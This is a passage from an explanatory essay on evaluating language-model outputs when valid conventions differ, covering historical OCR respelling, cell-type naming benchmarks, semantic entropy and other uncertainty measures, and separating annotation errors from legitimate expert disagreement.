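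### Old spellings that models change or add

A model can also respell a text after training on diplomatic transcriptions alone. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares TrOCR, which was designed for text recognition, with a version of the general model Qwen. Both were trained to copy eighteenth-century English print exactly, using about 195,000 images of single lines. Qwen had the lower character error rate, at 0.60% against 1.05%. TrOCR's changes to historical forms were mostly limited to joined letters such as æ, but Qwen also modernised whole words, changing "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ".

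Those changes broke the instructions but kept the words. Other changes replaced words, as when Qwen turned "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains" and "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced". No spelling convention connects those pairs. A dictionary check would miss all four changes because each result is a real word.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) had 12 models, most now superseded, transcribe pages from 428 eighteenth-century Russian books. Early in that century, Peter the Great had introduced a simplified typeface that dropped some medieval letters. The models often put such letters back, and GPT-4o did so in 59% of files. The resulting text mixes the spelling conventions of two periods, and a reader might easily mistake the extra letters for careful work. The simplest prompt may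 have encouraged this, since it asked the models to preserve "Old Russian" spelling, a term that usually refers to the medieval language.

This kind of mixing is unusually easy to detect because a historian can list the letters that an eighteenth-century book's printer used, even though nobody can list every sentence the book might contain. Levchenko therefore counts inserted letters that had gone out of use by then. A program could look for these letters even without a reference transcription, though a few might be genuine if the book quotes a medieval text.

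### Comparing texts under one convention

As with chord symbols, converting both texts to the same convention before comparing them removes many harmless mismatches. The table applies this to four examples by expanding abbreviations, modernising spelling and writing Roman numerals as ordinary numbers. The third comes from *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a misread numeral turned the Visigothic king Liuva II into "Liuva 11".

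| Reference | Output | CER as written | Both texts after conversion | CER after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dñs | dominus | 167% | dominus / dominus | 0% |
| Antient | Ancient | 14% | Ancient / Ancient | 0% |
| Liuva II | Liuva 11 | 25% | Liuva 2 / Liuva 11 | 29% |
| Maria | Marta | 20% | Maria / Marta | 20% |

The differences in convention disappear, leaving the two wrong identities. "Liuva 2" would have been a legitimate way to write the name of King Liuva II, but "Liuva 11" is not legitimate under any convention.

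Both scores are worth keeping because the CER after conversion shows how well the model read the page, and the original CER shows whether it also followed the requested convention. In the birth certificate study, the diplomatic network had a CER of 4.5% for the name of the department, which fell to zero when Bottaioli and colleagues ignored capitals and accents. Its only errors in that field were in the capitals.

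Conversion can hide real errors if it goes too far. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) replaces the old long s (ſ) with a modern s, which rarely matters outside the study of typography. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) goes further and ignores capitals, punctuation and every character outside the basic English set. This removes differences in how transcribers resolved ambiguities, but in a Spanish archive it could also hide the difference between the surnames Peña and Pena. Scoring programs apply different conversion rules, so CERs from two studies of comparable documents may not be comparable.

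Expanding abbreviations is riskier than replacing letters, because a program has to choose the expansion. If the evaluator uses a model for this, the model may introduce its own errors or turn two different readings into the same common word.

Some words have several valid normalised forms. In Old French, "mlt" (much) can stand for "molt" or "moult", and Clérice and colleagues note that both spellings may occur in the same text. An evaluator can allow for this by preparing several references and keeping the best score:

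score = lowest value of (edits needed to match reference r) / (length of r), over all references r

As with the item and set scores for chord charts, applying this formula to each word separately gives full marks to a transcription that switches between "molt" and "moult", while applying it to the whole passage penalises the switching. The right choice depends on whether the scribe switched too. References should include only expansions that the page supports. If one editor guessed Stephanus for "S. Parisiensis" and another guessed Severinus, adding both to the references would reward a model for guessing.

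The references have to come from people who looked at the page. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write the references for 315 pages, because most of them had no human transcription. The paper warns that the resulting scores measure agreement with Gemini and may favour systems that behave similarly. If Gemini filled a damaged line with a likely phrase and another system produced the same phrase, the invention would count as correct.

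The last step is to compare the remaining differences with the image. If the page supports the model's text, the reference contains an annotation error. If the page has a similar-looking word, the model has probably misread it. If nothing on the page corresponds to the model's text, the model invented it. Names, numbers and dates are worth checking first, because one character can change their meaning and the surrounding words rarely reveal the mistake.

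As "Marta" shows, it is not always clear from the output whether a model has misread a word or invented one. The model may have mistaken an i for a t, or it may have replaced one familiar name with another. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, but an archivist has to correct the name either way.

Sometimes the image doesn't settle the question, and experts who mark invented details in images often disagree. For *ATHAAR* (2026), a collection of scientific manuscripts in Arabic, two careful transcribers of the same four pages produced texts that differed by 2.6% of characters and 11.7% of words. The character rate ranged from 1.6% to 4.5% across pages. A model whose text differs from one transcriber's by 2% of characters may be as faithful to the page as the other transcriber, or it may have invented a name.

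### Naming cells from gene activity

Biologists face a similar problem when they name the cells in a tissue. Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes are active at each place in a slice of tissue. A program then groups cells with similar activity into clusters, and someone names each cluster from its marker genes, which are much more active in that cluster than in others. A language model can also be asked for the name.

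*Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares 20 specialised methods, but it also tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two language models that newer ones have since replaced. The tissue came from mouse spinal cord, mouse kidney, a human lymph node with cancer, and the brain of the axolotl, a salamander. The language models received only the ten strongest marker genes of each cluster and could answer with any name.

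Free-text answers rarely match the experts' names word for word, so GPT-4o also served as the judge. It graded each pair of names as a perfect match, a partial match worth half as much, or no match. Zhu and colleagues averaged the grades over all cells and repeated the test with two clustering programs, Leiden and BANKSY.

| Tissue | Clustering | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse kidney | Leiden | 0.81 | 0.74 |
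| Mouse kidney | BANKSY | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Human lymph node | Leiden | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Human lymph node | BANKSY | 0.36 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o scored higher than Claude on all four tissues when the cells were clustered with Leiden, but Claude scored higher on the two tissues shown here when they were clustered with BANKSY. The cells and the experts' names for them were the same each time, so the change in ranking came only from the choice of clustering program.

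Clustering matters this much because every cell in a cluster gets the same name. If a cluster contains two kinds of immune cells, 60 B cells and 40 macrophages, "B cells" is the best single name for it but is wrong for 40% of the cells. A grader who looked only at the final labels would blame the model for the clustering program's mistake.

The grading adds further uncertainty. A model that gets half the cells exactly right and the rest completely wrong receives the same average as one whose answers are all partly right. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, which may have raised its score, though not enough to keep it ahead under BANKSY.

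### Broader names and wrong names

According to Zhu and colleagues, when the models made errors, they usually confused related cell types. In the kidney, experts distinguished three segments of the proximal tubule, the part that reabsorbs most of the filtered fluid, and the models often called all three "proximal tubule", which is correct but less specific. In other cases, the models confused cells from unrelated lineages, or lines of development. Both models labelled cells of the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the fluid around the brain, as erythroid cells, which develop into red blood cells. GPT-4o also called injured proximal tubule cells "hepatocytes" (liver cells).

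The lymph node fits this description less well. There, both models often labelled macrophages, cancer-associated fibroblasts and plasma cells as "B cells". Plasma cells develop from B cells, but fibroblasts are connective tissue cells, not immune cells.

A cell ontology, a catalogue that links each cell type to the broader types that include it, can help to sort such cases. Biologists maintain a widely used one called the Cell Ontology. An evaluator finds the expert's label in the catalogue and follows the links upwards. If the model's label is on that path, it is a broader name for the same cell. If it lies below the expert's label, the model has made a more specific claim that needs its own evidence. If it is on another branch, the two labels conflict, and at least one of them is wrong. Ontologies also list synonyms, which the evaluator can accept straight away.

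*CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from human fat tissue. Experts had identified a group of cells as pericytes, which wrap around small blood vessels. A gene database search suggested "mural cells", and an earlier GPT-based tool answered "fibroblasts". The paper treats both answers as misclassifications. However, pericytes are a kind of mural cell, so "mural cells" is only too broad, while fibroblasts are a different kind of cell.

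Broader names should not earn full credit, or a model could score perfectly by answering "cell" every time. The spinal cord data contained 60 types, many of them kinds of neuron, and answering "neuron" for all of those would be correct but would not distinguish between them.

An ontology shows how two names are related but not which of them fits the cells. Marker genes can provide evidence for one or the other. Red blood cells and their precursors make haemoglobin, so an evaluator who doubts the label "erythroid" can check whether the cluster's haemoglobin genes are active. But RNA that leaks from damaged blood cells can make these genes appear active in neighbouring cells. A missing marker proves little if the instrument did not measure it, and the kidney experiment covered only 300 genes.

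Knowing where the sample came from can also help. Anyone who knows that the tissue is from a kidney can reject "hepatocytes" at once. The researchers gave the models only the gene names, so this error may be due more to the missing tissue information than to poor knowledge of anatomy.

Chen and colleagues automated the check on marker genes. Their system asks a language model for three candidate names and looks up the cluster's marker genes in CellxGene, a database that covers more than 41 million cells of 714 types. It then chooses the candidate in which those genes are most active on average. For the cells in fat tissue, the model proposed fibroblast, pericyte and adipocyte (fat cell), and the gene data correctly pointed to pericyte. Across nine datasets with 303 cell types, the combination worked better than either the language model or the database alone. However, like the systems that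 choose medical codes from search results, the system will return a wrong name if the right one is not among the candidates.

### Cells between types

The names experts give to cells are less certain in some tissues than in others, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. After a kidney injury, cells of the proximal tubule change their gene activity within hours, and some never fully recover. The specialised methods lost the most accuracy between four hours and two days after the injury, when many cells were between states. In the regenerating axolotl brain, even the best of these methods matched the experts' names for only 60% of cells.

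Some labels are conventions of a single laboratory. The spinal cord labels include "astrocyte-1" and "meninges-3", and a model given only genes cannot predict how the researchers numbered their groups. An evaluator should remove such numbers, or replace them with a description of the genes that define each group, before counting a mismatch as an error.

New cell types cause a different problem. The younger axolotl brain contained a cell population called dNBL3 that was missing from the older brain used as a reference. Most of the specialised methods can assign only names from their reference, so they would have labelled these cells as the most similar known type. Zhu and colleagues left the cells out of the scores. A language model can suggest a new name, but if no biologist uses that name, an evaluator can judge only whether the description behind it fits the genes.

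The hardest cases are cells that are turning from one type into another. In the developing axolotl brain, both language models called a group of neuroblasts (immature neurons) "radial glia" 61% of the time. Radial glia give rise to neuroblasts, and gene activity changes gradually along the way. The ontology lists the two types separately, and the marker genes may show that a cell has features of both, but neither shows when a radial glial cell should start to count as a neuroblast. A second group of experts might well have chosen a different point.

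## Does the model's own uncertainty show which it is?

Checking an answer against a list, a manuscript page or a cluster's marker genes takes time and often an expert. Asking the model the same question again is much easier. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, it gave three different months, a good reason to distrust all three dates. However, a model that learned from some musicians who write Δ and others who write "maj7" may also switch between the two signs without inventing anything. An evaluator can use variation in a model's answers to separate inventions from conventions only if they can tell where the variation comes from.

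### Measuring how much the meaning varies

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure variation in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with its usual randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
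3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy of the groups.

If P(c) is the probability of group c, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

When a model's probabilities are hidden, an evaluator can calculate semantic entropy from the share of answers in each group, where answers in a group have the same meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to one group, so ten such answers have an entropy of 0. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30.

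The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a correct one 79% of the time. For entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, the figure was 69%. The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old, but researchers still use semantic entropy as a baseline.

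Conventions first cause trouble in the second step, when a model groups the answers. Ten answers that alternate between Δ and "maj7" have an entropy of 0 if the model treats the two as the same chord, but 0.69 if it doesn't, which makes them look like guesses. The method can therefore set aside a difference in notation only when the grouping model can already interpret both notations.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure with dates. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

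Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, propose an uncertainty measure that adjusts for answers that differ only in how specific they are. It passes the probability of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it. Suppose a model names a cluster of kidney cells ten times, answering "proximal tubule" four times and "first segment of the proximal tubule" six times. Semantic entropy is 0.67, but the new measure is 0 because the general name is compatible with the specific one. If the six specific answers were split evenly between the first and third segments, which cannot both be right, the new measure would rise to 1.39. On questions with answers related in this way, it was up to 7.1% better than semantic entropy at separating correct from incorrect answers.

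### Two sources of variation

No grouping rule should merge labels that differ in meaning. In the Reuters news data that Peng and colleagues studied, the original guidelines classed national sports teams as locations, and the revised ones classed them as organisations. Suppose a model labels "Australia" in a match report ten times, five times as a location and five times as an organisation. Suppose it also labels "William Hill" ten times, five times as a person and five times as an organisation, in an article where a careful reader can tell that the name refers to the bookmaker and not its founder. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases, although the first split follows two sets of guidelines and the second is a guess.

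Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give these two sources of variation exact definitions. Write p* for the true distribution of answers, which for a matter of convention could be the share of experts who give each label. Write p for the distribution of the model's own answers. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, −Σ p* ln p, and it always splits into two parts:

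cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first part, H(p*) = −Σ p* ln p*, is aleatoric uncertainty. It is the spread that would remain even if the model had learned everything, because several answers are valid. The second part, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p), is epistemic uncertainty. It measures the gap between the model's answers and the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two match. (The equation holds because the terms with ln p* cancel when one adds the two parts.)

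If half of the experts follow each set of guidelines for national teams, the two examples work out as follows.

| Name | True distribution p* | Model's distribution p | H(p*) | KL(p*‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | location 50%, organisation 50% | location 50%, organisation 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| William Hill | person 0%, organisation 100% | person 50%, organisation 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

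The model reproduces expert practice perfectly for "Australia". For "William Hill", it gives the only valid answer half the time, so the gap is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. The output probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, so any score calculated from them alone must be the same for both names.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of answers and any output distribution. Suppose a model outputs a distribution p over K possible answers. If the true distribution is also p, epistemic uncertainty is 0. If the only valid answer is instead the one with the lowest probability under p, epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K, because the lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K. Since p is the same in both cases, no function of p can distinguish full knowledge from serious ignorance.

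This result is compatible with the success of semantic entropy because the usual tests contain only questions with a single correct answer. On such questions, high entropy is a bad sign because a model that divides its answers evenly between two options gives the correct one at most half the probability. Low entropy is usually a good sign if the model is accurate on average, because a confident answer is then more likely to be right than wrong.

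If an evaluator knows that experts are evenly divided, high entropy becomes a good sign, and low entropy shows that the model has missed some of the valid answers. Tomov and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is not harmful in itself, but evaluators seldom know in advance how much of it to expect.

### What happens when several answers are valid

To measure the damage, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true distribution of answers. They took two collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then counted the English Wikipedia passages that supported each valid answer. Heat had 31, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, so p* was 35%, 36% and 29%. This produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions have one correct answer.

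For each question, the researchers drew 30 answers from a model and calculated its true epistemic uncertainty. They then checked how often a method ranked two questions in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
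| Neural probe, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Neural probe, Gemma 3-12B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell almost to chance on MAQA. AmbigQA was easier, probably because many of its questions have one answer that dominates the counts. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods did worse than chance, as one would expect if low entropy had become a sign of error.

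An ensemble is a group of models whose answers an evaluator compares. The evaluator usually scores it by taking the entropy of the models' average distribution and subtracting the average entropy of the individual models. Suppose one model always labels "Australia" a location and another always labels it an organisation. The average distribution is half and half, with an entropy of 0.69, and each model alone has an entropy of 0, so the score is 0.69. Researchers normally interpret such a score as ignorance, but if each model has learned a different set of guidelines, their average matches the experts exactly.

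A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The impossibility proof does not cover probes, because a hidden state could contain information that never affects the answers. Tomov and colleagues can therefore conclude only that the probes they trained did poorly.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a mathematics question on which a model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe might catch that kind of mistake, which gives some reason to keep studying probes. It would still have to distinguish ignorance from a choice between valid answers, which the earlier probes failed to do.

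Unlike the proof, the measured drop is limited to the models tested, so it doesn't show how today's leading models would score. The main test used three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). The largest model in any of the tests, Gemma 3-27B, had 27 billion, and its score for semantic entropy fell even more steeply, from 0.93 to 0.52. The score for the smallest, with 1 billion, fell only from 0.78 to 0.69. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the valid answers, so the spread in their answers does reflect ignorance.

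The Wikipedia counts are a more serious limitation for anyone interested in conventions. Tomov and colleagues got similar results with counts from two other large text collections, but how often a text mentions an answer doesn't measure how valid the answer is. For their question about a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts give Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.89 by their formula, which gives a missing answer a probability of 0.01. A model that answers "Elsa" 60% of the time, "Anna" 30% and "Olaf" 10% gets a much lower uncertainty of 0.11, even though "Olaf" is wrong because he is a snowman.

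The score thus measures how well a model reproduces the whole range of answers, and a model that sticks to one legitimate convention will score badly. An evaluator looking for inventions would want to flag Olaf but not Elsa, which the experiment did not test directly. The proof still applies, because a model that splits its answers between two names has the same output distribution whether both names belong to princesses or only one does.

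### The same wrong answer every time

Some models hardly vary their answers. Tomov and colleagues found that after instruction tuning, entropy dropped to zero on most questions, including those with several valid answers. Most people use instruction-tuned models. If ten requests for a chord label all produce Δ, and ten requests for a way to load a JSONL file all produce the nonexistent `pandas.read_jsonl`, semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

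Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to detect consistent errors, such as those a model learns from false statements in its training data. But these errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time in some datasets.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate right answers from wrong ones with logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two options with scores of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 3 and 1, though higher scores may indicate that the model was trained on more relevant data. On the questions with uniform answers, where semantic entropy can do no better than 50%, the logit-based method reached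 between 59% and 67%. The improvement is small, and the method requires scores that many commercial services do not provide.

*Position*, a conference paper, calls uncertainty measurement for language models "just unsupervised clustering" in its full title. It argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are stable, not whether they are true. Stability also can't distinguish a specialist convention from an invention, however refined the clustering, because a careful specialist and a confident inventor can both be perfectly consistent.

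### Asking other models

A second model may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

average similarity within the model − average similarity to the other models

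Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, so that its similarity to itself is 1. If only one of four other models agrees with it and the rest give unrelated answers, its average similarity to the others is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. If all four agree, the score is 0. (Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation within a model aleatoric, whereas Tomov and colleagues reserve that word for variation among the true answers. Readers who compare the two papers have to keep this in mind.)

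In their main experiments, Hamidieh and colleagues had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions, solve mathematics problems, translate and summarise. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, its wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than its correct ones did. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding disagreement between models raised the score for separating right from wrong answers from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude.

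The method works best when a task has one correct answer and models phrase it alike. It helped much less with tasks such as summarising, where many answers are acceptable. A difference in convention creates the same problem. If one model learned the old guidelines for national teams and four learned the new ones, the first model will get a high score for a legitimate label.

Models can also agree on something false, particularly if they learned from the same texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore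 may not make a panel more independent.

A majority vote does not remove these shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

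Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since models that have little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers from each of two models, counts how many of the 25 pairings contain the same wrong answer, and then considers how often other models also converge on one wrong answer to that question. Similarly, when five models all produce the same odd chord symbol, an evaluator may not know whether they learned a real convention, copied the same faulty website, or made the same plausible guess.

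### Naming the convention and sampling again

Changing the prompt is more useful. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could mean a team or a player. A model that knows baseball might name either, but it should settle on one answer once the question specifies a team. Specifying a team will not help a model that does not know baseball settle on an answer.

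To test for conventions by the same reasoning, the evaluator first samples answers to the original prompt, then names one convention at a time and samples again. For "Australia" and "William Hill", the results might look like this.

| Prompt | Australia | Entropy | William Hill | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines named | location 5, organisation 5 | 0.69 | person 5, organisation 5 | 0.69 |
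| Original guidelines | location 10 | 0 | person 5, organisation 5 | 0.69 |
| Revised guidelines | organisation 10 | 0 | person 5, organisation 5 | 0.69 |

Naming the guidelines removes all the variation in the output for "Australia", so that variation came from the convention, but it removes none for "William Hill", where the model is guessing. The impossibility proof does not apply here because the evaluator has three output distributions for each name instead of one.

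Results will often fall between these extremes. If the model gave the expected label for "Australia" nine times out of ten under each set of guidelines, the remaining entropy would be 0.33. The convention would then account for 0.36 of the original 0.69.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced the general form of this calculation. If Y is the answer, X the original prompt and C a clarification added to it, then

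H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + average of H(Y|X, C)

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled across the clarifications. The last term is the average entropy that remains after clarification. The middle term is the part that depends on which clarification the prompt contains, and Hou and colleagues treat it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty due to an ambiguous prompt.

Hou and colleagues tested whether this term could identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, using GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 54.9. The new method scored 71.7 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8 with the correct ones from the dataset, so its performance depends heavily on the quality of the clarifications. Evaluators of specialist work have an advantage because they can often get the list of conventions from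 published guidelines or an expert.

For differences in notation, such as a model alternating between H7 and B7, the evaluator has to group answers by exact spelling, because a program that treats the two as one chord will report an entropy of 0. If the prompt names the German convention, the model should answer H7 every time, and if it names the English one, B7.

A prompt may leave more than one convention open. A model might label the same major seventh chord HΔ, Hmaj7, BΔ and Bmaj7 equally often, which gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Specifying German or English note names would reduce it to 0.69, and also specifying the sign for the seventh would reduce it to 0. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes a way to divide the entropy among the ambiguous parts of a prompt when the choices depend on each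 other. The method clarifies these parts in every combination and averages how much each one reduces the entropy. In the chord example, each choice would account for 0.69. A music publisher could use such a result to decide which instruction to add to the prompt.

Ten samples are enough for a rough check but can easily miss a rare answer. If a model gives a second label 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and thirty samples 4% of the time. An entropy of 0 after ten samples therefore does not rule out a second label.

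### Where the test goes wrong

If answers still vary after the evaluator names a convention, the model isn't necessarily guessing. The evaluator may have named the wrong convention. Suppose a model reading a guitar chart answers "C" half the time and "D" half the time because some guitarists name chords relative to a capo. Asking for English note names will leave the entropy at 0.69, but asking for chords at their sounding pitch should reduce it to 0. The model may also have learned too little about a real but rare house style to follow it, in which case the test reveals ignorance of the convention rather than of the music.

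Some items have several valid answers under a single convention, such as "molt" and "moult" for the Old French abbreviation "mlt". *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes such cases from its analysis of clarification methods.

Nahum and colleagues focus on two other ways answers can mislead. In what they call inflation, a model changes its answer when a clarification is reworded, even though the meaning is the same. An evaluator might then mistake sensitivity to wording for a difference of convention. Using several phrasings of each instruction would help expose this. In suppression, a model that lacks knowledge gives the same guess under every interpretation, which hides a real ambiguity.

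Their solution is to have a language model list the possible interpretations of a question, without answering it, and to measure how much those interpretations vary. Across three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that use answers (63.3 against 60.9 on the same scale as before) and generated between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text. It can show that a labelling task allows more than one convention, but an evaluator still has to look at a particular label to tell whether it is invented.

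The test can fail when a model invents the same output every time. For example, if the model suggests the invented function `pandas.read_jsonl` ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 both before and after the evaluator names a convention, so there is no variation for the convention to explain.

An invention can also look exactly like a convention. A charter might identify a person only as "S. Parisiensis". Suppose that a model, given no instructions about editorial practice, expands the S to Stephanus five times and Severinus five times. When the prompt asks for French editorial practice, it writes Stephanus all ten times, and when the prompt asks for German practice, it writes Severinus all ten times. This could happen if French editions in the training data mentioned a Stephanus more often and German ones a Severinus. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, just as it did for "Australia", but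 the model has invented both names, because neither practice has a rule that determines who S. was.

To catch this, the evaluator should write down, before sampling, what each convention requires. With the two sets of guidelines for news text, the evaluator can predict that a national team will be labelled "location" under one and "organisation" under the other. But nobody can predict Stephanus from knowing that an editor is French. If no prediction is possible, a fall in entropy is not evidence of a convention.

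Another precaution is to include a convention that does not exist, such as a made-up school of editing. Language models often go along with impossible requests, as Dasu and colleagues found when they asked for code that used nonexistent packages. If naming the made-up convention makes the answers as uniform as naming a real one does, the fall in entropy shows only that the prompt's wording affects the model's choice.

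## Who can judge when the experts disagree?

If a model gives the same name every time, sampling it again cannot show that the name is a guess. The evaluator eventually has to ask an expert, and a second expert may well give a different answer. Some of these disagreements will be human label variation, where both experts have valid reasons, and some will be annotation error, but the evaluator can't tell which from the labels alone.

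Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement by collecting reasons as well as labels. Their annotators explained every label they gave and, at least a month later, judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense.

### Two rounds of judgement

The task was natural language inference, in which annotators assume that a premise is true and decide whether a hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators, the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics, labelled the same 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.

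In the second round, each annotator saw all the explanations for an item without the writers' names and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each one made sense for its label. The four annotators made 7,732 judgements in total. A label is kept if at least one annotator who gave it still accepts their own explanation. Otherwise, it counts as an error.

In one premise, a newspaper's price for preprints, such as advertising supplements, "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each. The hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The annotators were split across all three labels.

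| Label and author | Explanation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, annotator 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | no | no | no | no (own) |
| Neutral, annotator 1 | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | yes (own) | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral, annotator 3 | The text does not give the maximum cost | yes | yes | yes (own) | yes |
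| Contradiction, annotator 2 | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | no | no (own) | yes | yes |

Under the rule, entailment and contradiction are errors because the annotators who chose them withdrew them, which leaves neutral as the only valid label. If a majority of the other three annotators had decided instead, contradiction would have counted as valid.

Annotator 2 was probably right to withdraw it, since "as low as" sets only a minimum. But people often read a quoted price as approximate, and on that looser reading $5 does conflict with 5 cents. Guidelines could specify either reading.

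Other withdrawals are more clear-cut. For an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose entailment and explained that "the speaker does not understand", although neither sentence in the item mentions a speaker. All four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it, who may have had a different item in mind. Without the explanation, the label would have looked like an unusual reading of the text.

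The published version of the paper gives these totals:

| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their author accepts | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accept | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for four annotators. This version gives partial credit when their sets of labels overlap. After 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were withdrawn, many items still had more than one label, so a good deal of the variation remained even after the annotators had reconsidered.

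Part of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because deleting the labels that other annotators reject brings the remaining labels closer together even if the majority is wrong. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, since each author decided alone. But the authors could see the other explanations, and some may have deferred to the majority instead of recognising a mistake. Removing the names reduces that pressure, but an annotator can still see that three people chose another label.

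### Mistakes that annotators stand by

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a model that shows which errors a second look can catch. They treat a label as a measurement, which may differ from the true value for several reasons. For annotator i, item j and occasion t,

label = true label of item j + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

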